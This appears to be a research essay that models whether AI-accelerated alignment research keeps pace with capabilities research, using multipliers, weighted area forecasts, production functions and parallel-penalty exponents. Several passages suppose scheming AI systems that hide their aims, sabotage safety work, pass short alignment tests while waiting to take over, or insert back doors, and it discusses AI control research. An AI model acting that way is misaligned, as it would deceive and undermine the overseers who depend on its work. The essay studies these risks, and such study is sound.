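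At least some of these figures are labor multipliers, but the cancellation argument requires progress multipliers. The roadmap describes the initial factor of 3 as a speed-up of labor. It does not label the factor of 15, but that is very likely a labor multiplier too. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which raises labor to the power 0.55 to get progress, 15 times the labor gives 4.4 times the progress, close to the progress multiplier of 5 that AI 2027 gave for the superhuman coder. The average of 3 for safety is more ambiguous, because the roadmap introduces it after comparing labor multipliers but calls it an acceleration of safety research and development.

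Whether alignment research falls behind depends on what the multiplier of 3 for safety measures. Under the 0.55 rule, the multiplier for capabilities progress would rise from 1.8 to 4.4 over the period, averaging 2.9. Safety research keeps pace if the 3 refers to results, but if it refers to labor, the outcome depends on how much of the extra labor turns into results. The next table shows the years of alignment progress per year of capabilities progress under different readings.

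| Reading of the exponent 0.6 | AI research speed-up of 3 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relates two progress multipliers | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| It relates two labor multipliers, and both fields depend on compute equally | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| It relates two labor multipliers, and alignment research does not depend on compute | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.26 |

The bottom row also applies if the figure for AI research measures labor and the figure for safety measures results. The top row is the simplest way to use the exponent, but it fits the roadmap's wording worst. Under the labor reading, alignment would break even only if labor had an exponent of about 0.92 in alignment research, compared with 0.55 in capabilities research.

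If AI systems are weak at alignment work, developers would also have to wait longer to hand that work to them. The roadmap recommends a pause once AI systems are generally capable enough to automate both AI research and technical safety research. If they are comparatively bad at conceptual work that is hard to check, they will reach that point late, when capabilities research may already be extremely fast. Greenblatt's co-author gave an 80 percent interval of 5 to 100 for the speed-up of AI research at that point and said he was quite uncertain. If these are progress multipliers and the exponent of 0.6 holds, alignment research would by then be gaining 0.53 years for each year of capabilities progress at a speed-up of 5, and 0.16 years at a speed-up of 100.

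### A forecast for ten areas of research

A single exponent treats alignment research as one activity, although some of it is routine programming and some is close to philosophy. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* divides the question by research area. Its author points out that the usual forecasts of automated AI research treat the field as one category, and asks in which order AI will make ten areas progress ten times as fast as they do today. An area can reach that speed without full automation, for example if AI takes over its most laborious tasks. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and the author expects roughly the same conclusions for any factor between 2 and 30.

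Five of the areas belong to safety research:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- alignment theory;
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems on work that people cannot easily judge;
- AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a system even if it is misaligned;
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

The other five belong to capabilities research: better algorithms for pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from text), methods for training a model further, the production and selection of training data, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), and the efficiency of training and running models.

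The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for conditions that favor a speed-up, and took a weighted average. Safety research averages 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. The averages for each factor, recalculated from the published scores, show which factors account for the 1.24-point gap.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to capabilities' lead |
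|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Available data, such as papers and code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| Progress limited by labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate the area | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.30 |

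A scheming AI, meaning a misaligned system that hides its aims, might deliberately do poor work or sabotage projects. The author expects this to affect safety research far more than capabilities research. On feedback quality, the author cites Carlsmith, who separates research with a clear number to improve from research that relies on thinking alone. The author also cites the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who considers red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and evaluations easier to automate than threat modeling or interpretability work that needs new insight.

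The two groups overlap somewhat, which the averages don't show. Agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35, followed by efficiency (7.09), data production (6.22) and later-stage training (6.21). The next three are all safety areas: evaluations of dangerous capabilities (5.93), control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53). Pre-training algorithms score only 5.37 because researchers need so much compute to test them. Scalable oversight (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04) score lowest.

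Control and capability evaluations are useful for safety, but they do not make a system pursue what its developers intend. Excluding them lowers the average of the three remaining safety areas to 4.78 and widens the lead of capabilities research from 1.24 to 1.67. Forecasts about "safety research" can be too optimistic about alignment because some of the safety research that AI can most easily speed up is not alignment research.

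The scores rank the areas but do not measure speed, so we cannot convert a lead of 1.24 points into an exponent. The forecast supports the direction of Greenblatt's estimate but provides no evidence about its size.

Even a short lag between the two fields can allow years of capabilities progress. In the author's pessimistic scenario, capabilities research reaches ten times its present speed in 2030, but alignment research doesn't see large speed-ups until 2032. At that speed, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress in those two years. A faster takeoff would shorten the lag. If the alignment multiplier is the capabilities multiplier raised to the power 0.6, it reaches 10 when the capabilities multiplier reaches 46. If the multiplier in AI 2027's superseded table grows by a constant percentage per year of progress between milestones, capabilities research gets from 10 to 46 in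 less than four months. In that time, it makes about seven years of progress, while alignment research makes about two.

### How the author made the scores

The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. For each area, the author skimmed a sample of papers and read AI-written reports about researchers' daily work before choosing the scores. The scores for available data also drew on the number of papers on Google Scholar, and those for required insight drew on ratings of ten papers per area by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored every area on every factor. In the final number, the author's judgment has a weight of five eighths and the language models' ratings have a weight of three eighths.

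The language models are a weak independent check because they were trained on much of the same published discussion that the author read, in which many writers describe alignment as conceptual and hard to verify. Interviews with researchers about their actual tasks would be better evidence. The author recommends such interviews but had conducted only one, as a pilot.

The author also notes that the model leaves out how well each area's work divides among parallel workers, where people hold up research, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers move between areas. It also doesn't account for the possibility that some problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones first. More capable AI systems might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

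### Changing the weights

The author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Since the scores are public, anyone can recalculate the averages with different ones.

| Weights | Safety | Capabilities | Lead of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |
| All seven factors equal | 4.34 | 7.02 | 2.68 |
| No weight on scheming | 5.40 | 6.34 | 0.94 |
| No weight on feedback quality | 5.94 | 6.02 | 0.08 |
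| No weight on feedback quality or scheming | 6.27 | 5.83 | −0.43 |
| Weight on compute raised from 2.5 to 5.4 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |

Capabilities research keeps its lead without any single factor, but removing feedback quality nearly eliminates that lead. Of the two factors with the largest weights, better feedback adds 1.18 points to the lead and a greater need for compute subtracts 1.05. Most of the remaining lead comes from routine engineering, scheming and commercial incentives.

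The weight on compute would have to more than double to produce a tie on its own, raising its share of the total weight from 29 to 47 percent. A reader who believes that compute limits capabilities research that severely, and that alignment research needs little of it, could accept every score in the forecast and still reject its conclusion.

Combined changes can reverse the order. Someone who expects AI systems not to scheme only has to reduce the weight on feedback quality from 2.5 to about 0.6 to get a tie. That is still a large reduction, because it makes clear feedback less important than task length.

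The forecast is more robust for alignment in the narrow sense, which leaves control and capability evaluations out of the safety average. Capabilities research then still leads by about half a point when feedback quality gets no weight, and the scores tie only if the weight on compute reaches 6.3.

All of these tests keep the author's scores. If the scores themselves are biased toward capabilities research, no choice of weights will reveal it.

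### Whether capabilities research will keep its good feedback

In the comments on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, one reader argued that the forecast relies too much on scheming and judges capabilities research by today's AI systems. The reader had overlooked the weights and later withdrew part of the criticism about scheming, but still thought forecasters should consider cases with and without scheming AI systems separately. The author agreed that a more sophisticated model would do this. The published forecast instead halves the weight on scheming because scheming may not happen. Capabilities research comes first either way, leading by 1.51 points with the full weight of 0.8 and by 0.94 with no weight.

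The objection about future systems is harder to answer. For now, capabilities researchers can tell whether a change has improved a system by testing it on tasks that take minutes or hours. If a future system does well at almost everything that takes a week but fails at projects that take months, short tests will no longer distinguish a better version from a worse one, and a long test may take long enough to hold up the research. Researchers will then have to work hard to speed up long tests or find a quick measurement that predicts their results.

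The author was willing to defer to the reader on task length but asked for the reasoning, and whether it applied to every area of capabilities research. The author added that the quality of feedback, more than scheming, was the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first. The reader then exempted efficiency and pre-training. Efficiency researchers hold a system's abilities constant and measure its cost. Pre-training researchers can use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which they can calculate quickly however capable the model is. The reader also concluded that the problem concerned feedback quality, the most important factor in the forecast, more than task length.

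This problem may affect alignment research less. The field's central question is whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. The most direct test would be to give the system enough power to take over and see what it does. Nobody could run that test safely, so alignment researchers already depend on substitutes, many of which are short.

The published scores allow a rough test of the objection, which applies to later-stage training, data production and agent scaffolding. If the feedback scores for these three areas fall to the safety average of 3.4, the lead of capabilities research shrinks from 1.24 to 0.62. Another commenter expects developers to run short of pre-training data in the early 2030s, which would leave them without a good general measure of progress. If pre-training algorithms also lose their good feedback, the lead shrinks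 to 0.39. The objection could therefore remove most of the lead, but would not reverse the order by itself. If scheming were also given no weight, capabilities research would still be ahead by about 0.04. Safety research would take the lead if the weight on compute also rose from 2.5 to more than about 3.4.

Short tests of alignment can also give wrong answers, because a misaligned system that is waiting for a chance to act would pass many of them. A long test of capability is slow, but it usually shows whether the system can do the work. The objection therefore shows that capabilities researchers may lose their advantage in how quickly they get feedback, though they could keep much of their advantage in how reliable it is.

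Ben West, another commenter, proposed adding a factor for how useful a large number of mediocre results is. A thousand mediocre ideas for better pre-training would be worth little, but control researchers could use a thousand examples of an AI system inserting a back door into software, even if the examples would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this factor favors control and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but it also favors data production, which the forecast counts as capabilities research, and it helps alignment theory very little. The author left it out of the model, judging that it would not change the conclusions.

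### What developers could change

None of the seven factors is entirely fixed. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes that safety researchers build more benchmarks and realistic test cases, so that more of their work has a measurable result. Detailed project proposals would leave less for the AI system to invent, and published notes on failed experiments would give it more to learn from. The author acknowledges that several of these measures could also help to automate capabilities research.

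Better feedback alone would probably not be enough for safety research to tie with capabilities research. The average feedback score in safety research would have to rise from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above the current average for capabilities research. Safety results would have to be easier to check than capabilities results, which researchers can read off a benchmark.

The author also suggests that a company apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. With a capabilities multiplier of 15 and an exponent of 0.6, that month would yield about five months of alignment progress, while capabilities researchers continued with the older model. The company would lose part of its lead over competitors with each delay.

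A larger change could come from the share of AI labor a company assigns to alignment. The exponent of 0.6 assumes that share stays constant. Suppose a company raises the share from 1 to 20 percent. Forethought's parallel penalty, which happens to use the same exponent, turns 20 times as many workers into about 6 times as much effective labor. If alignment results rise in proportion, this makes up for alignment's smaller multiplier until capabilities research reaches a multiplier of about 90. The calculation assumes the extra workers can help with whatever limits alignment research. If researchers already have more results than they can verify, a sixfold increase in labor would produce much less than six times the progress.

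## The case that alignment research keeps pace because it needs less compute

Alignment research could have a smaller labor multiplier than capabilities research and still advance as fast. Limited compute for experiments keeps the progress multiplier below the labor multiplier, so if alignment researchers need less compute, they can turn more of their extra labor into progress.

*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* is an online discussion of an essay that doubts companies will do this. One participant suggests that alignment research might gain more from AI than capabilities research does, because compute shortages would hold alignment research back less. In principle, people could also do much of alignment research as pure theory, with no compute.

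### A simple production function

A production function relates the inputs of an activity to its output. The simplest one that fits this argument is:

progress = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

If compute stays fixed, the progress multiplier equals the labor multiplier raised to the power a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much progress depends on labor. Greenblatt's rule of thumb sets a at 0.55.

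The table gives an example with assumed exponents. Capabilities research has a labor multiplier of 15, the figure for the superhuman coder. Alignment research has a multiplier of 5.1, which is 15 raised to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6.

| Field | Labor multiplier | Exponent a | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 15 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Alignment | 5.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Alignment | 5.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
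| Alignment | 5.1 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Alignment | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Alignment, with no need for compute | 5.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

With a third of the labor multiplier, alignment research nearly keeps pace at an alignment exponent of 0.8, ties with capabilities research at 0.83, and moves ahead at 0.9. As long as Greenblatt's 0.6 holds, the exponent needed to tie is the capabilities exponent divided by 0.6. If the capabilities exponent is above 0.6, the exponent needed to tie is above 1, so alignment research falls behind even if it needs no compute.

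### What spending reveals about the exponent

Economists often estimate such exponents from budgets. If a company buys the mix of labor and chips that gives it the most research for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) weights the growth of each research input by its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the labor exponent for capabilities research is one third, 15 times the labor speeds up that research by a factor of only 2.5, and alignment research keeps pace if its own exponent is above 0.56.

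*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the labor exponent much higher, at 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending in American data. Capabilities research would then speed up 6.7 times, too fast for alignment research to match at any exponent. But 0.7 describes research in general and is probably too high for AI companies, which spend unusually large sums on computing. The estimate of one third is probably too low, because it counts only human salaries as labor. It should also include the cost of running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that.

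Budgets are a worse guide to how much compute alignment research needs, because companies decide how many chips their alignment teams get. A team with few chips will spend most of its budget on people even if more chips would help it greatly, so its low use of compute is weak evidence that it needs little.

### How much compute different kinds of alignment work need

There are few public figures on how much compute each kind of research needs. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear how companies divide their experimental compute, and ask them to publish the breakdown by research area. The claim that alignment research needs less compute is strongest for theory. Someone trying to prove that a training method cannot produce a certain kind of misalignment needs little besides time to think. An AI system doing the same work needs chips to run on, but the formula counts those chips as labor.

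Another participant in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* extended the premise to most current safety research and could not recall any safety experiment close to the scale of training a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time). This is only an impression, as the participant did not feel well informed about the question.

Interpretability is a counterexample. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a search by Anthropic researchers for features, which are patterns inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to concepts. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of them. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training the model. Researchers can study a small model or a few features with little compute, but a complete search might be among the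 most compute-intensive experiments in AI. Extra labor would help most if it produced a method that needs less compute.

The compute needed to create a deliberately misaligned model depends on how realistic the model has to be. Researchers can take a finished model and briefly train it to behave as they imagine a scheming system would, which takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training. But the result may differ greatly from a system that became misaligned on its own. To find out whether ordinary training produces scheming, they would have to repeat much of that training, possibly several times with different settings. As these experiments become more realistic, their compute needs approach those of capabilities research.

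Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so access limits tests on frontier systems more than chips do. The newest models may exist only inside the company that built them, and outside researchers can test them only if the company agrees. Researchers also need new tests for each new system, because the old results may not apply to it.

The essay points out that Anthropic has justified building frontier systems partly by saying that it needs them for safety research. If Anthropic is right, the essay argues, alignment experiments will need more compute as systems grow, and alignment research will lose its supposed advantage. The author suspects that people underrate theoretical approaches, so the objection is mainly to companies claiming both that safety research needs frontier systems and that alignment research needs less compute.

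Alignment research speeds up less than in the best case if it needs both work that uses little compute and work that uses a lot. Suppose that half of the time people would need to find an alignment solution is theory, with an exponent of 1, and the other half is frontier experiments, with an exponent of 0.5. At a labor multiplier of 5.1, the theory goes 5.1 times as fast and the experiments 2.3 times. If the solution needs both, the whole project goes 3.1 times as fast, which is a smaller speed-up than capabilities research gets in the example. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect in capabilities research, where AI might improve one necessary part of training but not another. Progress is then fast for a while, but stalls unless AI also speeds up the other part.

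### Who gets the compute

The calculations so far hold alignment's compute constant, but a company could increase it. Suppose the company raises alignment researchers' share of experimental compute from 1 percent to 10 percent. Even at an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies alignment progress by another 3.2, for a total of 7.1. Capabilities research's share falls from 99 percent to 90 percent, which slows it by about 5 percent. The gain for alignment is large because it starts with so little compute, and it assumes that alignment researchers have enough good experiments to run.

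A company might have enough compute for some very large alignment experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to other experiments and training. An alignment experiment as large as all of those final runs combined would have needed about another 10 percent. That is a large share, but a company could spare it without giving up most of its other research.

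Companies' willingness to put compute into alignment is less certain. The essay predicts that they will assign almost all AI researchers to capabilities, as they now do with people, because a competitor will always be only a few months behind. One reader suggests that companies may give compute to alignment only where misalignment visibly slows their products. Projects whose value shows up only in much stronger systems would then get little, even if they scored well on cost.

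### If labor cannot replace compute

The formula above assumes that labor can partly make up for missing compute. Researchers with few chips can design experiments more carefully, or test an idea on small models first. But at some point they may have to run the large experiment anyway. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far labor can replace compute at AI companies.

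They use a more general production function, in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, labor and compute replace each other easily. At 1, the function reduces to the simple formula. Below 1, a shortage of either input caps progress, and at 0, extra labor is useless without a matching increase in compute. To estimate σ, they look at how much companies shifted from staff toward compute as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

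The estimate of σ depends on what counts as the second input. With raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labor replaces compute easily. When the input is instead the number of experiments near the size of the newest model that a company could run, each experiment needs more compute as models grow, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

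Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, which holds the number of frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, though it is below 1 and the original is above it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labor, but leaves a full account to future research.

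For the comparison between the two fields, the value of σ matters as much as the exponents. If m is the labor multiplier and w is labor's weight at the start, the progress multiplier at fixed compute is:

(w × m^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table applies this to the earlier example, with the exponents replaced by weights of 0.5 for capabilities and 0.8 or 0.9 for alignment.

| σ | Capabilities, 15 times the labor | Alignment, 5.1 times the labor, weight 0.8 | Alignment, weight 0.9 |
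|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People sometimes object that labor substitutes too poorly for compute to allow a large speed-up of research, and the lower rows support this. At a σ of 0.5, capabilities research could never go more than twice as fast, even with unlimited labor, while alignment research could go 5 or 10 times as fast. Poor substitution reduces the speed-up in both fields, but less in alignment research because that field depends less on compute. It therefore favors alignment research relative to capabilities research unless σ is close to 0, where neither field speeds up except in work that needs no compute.

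The argument is weaker when researchers can easily substitute labor for compute. In the top row, capabilities researchers can work around the chip shortage and keep most of the advantage of their larger labor multiplier. Even alignment research that needed no compute would reach only 5.1, compared with 6.4 for capabilities. The argument therefore requires compute to hold capabilities research back considerably. If alignment depends on compute as much as capabilities research does, with a weight of 0.5, it falls behind in every row except the last.

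Better software can loosen the compute limit on both fields. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that fixed compute limits how many experiments a company can run in parallel, but expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. They cite an OpenAI finding that image recognition in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the compute it took to get the same results in 2012. Alignment researchers gain from this if they can learn what they need from systems of a given ability, but gain much less if they need the newest systems. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase effective compute for training and research in the same proportion, so a company can run no more frontier experiments than before.

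### Cheap work that nobody can judge

Experiments that need little compute speed up a field only if researchers can tell which results are good. The ten-area forecast treats low compute needs as an advantage for safety research but still ranks alignment theory last. Carlsmith thinks developers still need to work out how to evaluate automated alignment research, especially work they can't test by experiment or check with formal methods. Theory that doesn't need chips is often work of this kind.

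A commenter on Carlsmith's essay extends the point to whole fields. Companies can eventually judge capabilities research by revenue, or by the economy's output of chips and electricity, and they can recover from mistakes and retry. Alignment research depends on human judgment, which may be wrong, and a serious failure may leave no chance to try again.

In the production function, this problem lowers the labor multiplier. The example gives all alignment work the same multiplier of 5.1, but the work with the highest exponent may well have the lowest multiplier. If AI only doubles the useful labor in theoretical work, that work advances only twice as fast, even with an exponent of 1. Experimental work with clear results might have a labor multiplier of 10 and an exponent of 0.6, and would advance 4 times as fast, slightly ahead of capabilities research in the example. Carlsmith hopes that developers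 can do much of the experimental alignment research first and use it to help automate the conceptual part safely. On that plan, progress in theory would depend on experiments, and therefore on compute.

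## The case that alignment research needs serial time and rare insight

A count of researcher-years treats a thousand people working on a problem for a month as equal to one person working on it for 83 years. Some alignment researchers think this is wrong for the research that matters most. They believe the field still lacks a few basic ideas, and that such ideas come from very few people, each following a long chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. If they are right, a developer could run enough copies of an AI to produce a million researcher-years and still lack the ideas when the window ends.

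### Chains that more people cannot shorten

In a toy model from this camp, aligning an AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 go to five-year projects that different people can do in parallel. The other 100 go to four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with 36 on the five-year projects and one on each long problem. A field of 600, about the present size of technical safety research, would also need 25 years.

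Finnveden's cluster, at 57,500 researcher-years per month, would supply the 1,000 researcher-years in about half a day. But each of his AI researchers works only 15 times as fast as a person, so in three months each could do less than four years of serial thinking. Even a five-year project would take four months, and each long problem would still take 20 months.

In the toy model, time can be worth more than labor. Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, and some line of research would complete all 900 years of divisible work but bring its arrival two years closer. There would then be too little time to finish the long problems, so the trade would be a disaster. People in this camp use the example to argue against colleagues who justify capabilities research by the alignment work it makes possible.

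The numbers are invented, although the person who proposed them considered 25 years optimistic. The evidence for long chains comes from the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry each took years of concentrated work on basic concepts. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until students who grew up with them know enough to see the fault and are young enough to start again. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join the field.

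These examples are better evidence about people than about AI systems. Much of the time between scientific generations goes into growing up, studying and displacing older scientists, and a new copy of an AI system needs none of that. But every copy has learned from the existing literature, so all of them may start with the same mistaken concepts.

### Why researchers may not add up

The same camp doubts that talented researchers' progress adds up, even when they work at the same time. People who can open a new direction in alignment usually have their own picture of the problem. Hiring another such person gives the field another direction, which raises the chance that at least one direction works but doesn't speed up the first. Assistants who don't share a researcher's picture can help only with the parts the researcher can already explain.

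In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and skeptics often thought that generating research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. One participant said that ideas have a long tail, with many mediocre ones and a few that matter a great deal. The participants were discussing AI research in general, but if alignment has the same long tail, most of a large total of researcher-years will go into ideas of little value.

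Running many AI copies at once makes finding a rare insight more likely, but how much more depends on how different their attempts are. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds the missing idea. If 46,000 AI researchers, the number in Finnveden's cluster, each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent. But copies of one system tend to think alike, and a thousand groups of them might produce the same 20 insights 50 times each. If the 46,000 researchers made only 20 distinct attempts between them, the chance would fall to 0.2 percent.

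The economist Trammell considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of current systems (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He argues that even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects the problem to be temporary, because developers can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains and should eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

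In a small experiment, *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories working in parallel with a single one. The three reached the same levels of accuracy sooner, but they cost $280 to run instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant. That is a good trade for someone short of time. However, the laboratories were trying to raise a measured score, which is much easier to do by trial and error than finding a new concept.

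More computing power might produce better researchers as well as more of them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* models a millionfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It estimates that there would be a thousand times as many AI copies, that they would run four times as fast, and that their rank in a profession would improve by a factor of 100 million. Each factor of ten in rank is like choosing the best member of the profession from ten Earths instead of one. Insight that is rare among people might then be common among AI systems. But a developer gets those systems by continuing capabilities research, which Finnveden's cautious group has stopped.

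### Estimates of the parallel penalty

Takeoff models usually express the parallel penalty as an exponent, k, on the number of copies, N:

effective labor = N^k × serial speed

At k = 1 the copies add up completely, and at k = 0 extra copies contribute nothing. Forethought sets k at 0.6.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses ¾ for k, which appears as λ in an equation from growth economics. In that equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for a different loss, which is that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Estimating k therefore requires separating two effects that usually occur together, because fields tend to add researchers as their problems get harder.

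Other values of k range from 0.7, used in an earlier takeoff model, down to 0.4, which one forecaster traces to studies of software engineering. Some people see evidence for 0.2. A forecaster who had lowered his own median to 0.4 conceded that there is very little evidence to settle the matter. The discussion that followed revealed that he might have been including compute shortages in his exponent, while the person questioning him meant only the loss from working in parallel. Anyone who takes a low k from an estimate that includes compute shortages and then applies a separate compute limit will count the shortage twice.

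An exponent that is plausible for a small change in the number of researchers may be absurd for a large one. At k = 0.4, a thousand researchers equal a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But they also equal one researcher who works 16 times as fast, which seems unreasonable because it would let a single person of average skill compete with a leading AI company. It is therefore safer to start from a team of realistic size and apply the exponent only to growth beyond it.

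Evidence from human teams could mislead in either direction. As a field grows, it hires less able people and pays higher salaries, so its spending rises faster than its useful labor, and the penalty looks worse than it is. Copies of an AI system do not get less able as their number grows. Trammell adds that they can easily share code and experimental logs. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that k might fall as the number of copies rises, because a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving each additional copy with work that is harder to share.

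### A million researcher-years in one month

The choice of k matters most for the largest totals. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the alignment researcher Byrnes (2025) points out that AI 2027 requires millions of researcher-years to reach superintelligence, which he finds implausibly high. In the scenario's main storyline, 330,000 copies of an automated researcher think at 57 times human speed in October 2027. Multiplying the two numbers and dividing by 12 gives about 1.6 million researcher-years for that month. A team of 100 people would need about 16,000 years to accumulate that many.

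One of the scenario's forecasters replied that the comparison depends on the parallel penalty. The 330,000 copies are 3,300 times as many workers as the team of 100. If they made such a team only 50 times faster, the month would be worth 50 × 57 ÷ 12 years of the team's work, or about 240 years. This reply implies a k of about 0.48, the solution to 3,300^k = 50. The table gives the result for other values of k.

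| k | Source of the value | Years of work by a team of 100, done in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No penalty | about 16,000 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2,100 |
| 0.7 | An earlier takeoff model | 1,400 |
| 0.6 | Forethought | 610 |
| 0.48 | Implied by the reply | 240 |
| 0.4 | Attributed to studies of software engineering | 120 |
| 0.2 | Lowest value in the discussion | 24 |

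The size of the starting team matters almost as much as the exponent. With k at 0.48 and a starting team of 100, the month is worth about 24,000 researcher-years. Applying the same exponent to all 330,000 copies, as if the team had started with one person, gives only 2,200.

None of these choices affects the serial time. A copy running at 57 times human speed does 4.75 years of thinking in a month, whether it works alone or alongside 330,000 others. That is less than a fifth of the time one long problem takes in the toy model.

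*AI 2027* itself assumes that most of the AI labor has little effect on the pace of research. In September 2027 of the scenario, 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is also only about 50 times as fast. That is the speed-up one would expect if the human staff worked 50 times faster and the additional copies contributed nothing. The scenario attributes the shortfall to a lack of compute for experiments.

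Byrnes is pessimistic about automated alignment research for another reason. He expects superintelligence to come from a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and to need only 0 to 30 researcher-years of further work after that kind of AI first does something impressive. He thinks that once such a system could help with alignment, it could very easily invent superintelligence, while alignment would still require difficult conceptual work and anticipating new problems. If he is right, there would be hardly any time in which AI speed-up could add alignment researcher-years. The AI 2027 forecaster disagreed, noting that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand researcher-years already go into frontier AI each year, and that the remaining gap looks larger than a year's progress.

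Much of Byrnes's argument depends on his expectation, stated in June 2025, that language models will remain research tools and never become autonomous researchers. If they do become autonomous, developers could have a period of using them for research that the future AI he expects would not provide. Even then, his claim that alignment needs difficult conceptual work could be true.

### A limit that no exponent captures

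With a fixed exponent above 0, doubling the number of copies always speeds up research by the same proportion. But in the toy model, adding a forty-first researcher does not change the finishing date. Trammell argues that in real research, too, adding researchers can speed up the work only so much. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

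He therefore proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labor or "parallelization technology", which is the means to divide that labor and put the results back together. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator that would let engineers test many factory designs at once. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or research could settle at a higher but steady growth rate.

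Trammell writes about technology in general and AI research in particular, and he thinks a shortage of research labor has usually been the tighter limit in the past. His argument may apply more strongly to a short window, because the number of copies can jump as soon as a developer finishes training a system, while finding better ways to divide the work takes research. Early in the window, a developer may have far more copies than it knows how to use.

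He notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, and suggests an experiment. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and observe when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Fixing the period would help separate the parallel penalty from the growing difficulty of the problem.

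### Trading copies for speed

The most direct reply to the serial argument is that fast copies also finish long chains of thought sooner. Under Steinhardt's rule, a developer can also trade 125 copies for one that works 25 times as fast, which cuts total output by four fifths. In the October 2027 example, that would leave 2,640 copies working at 1,425 times human speed.

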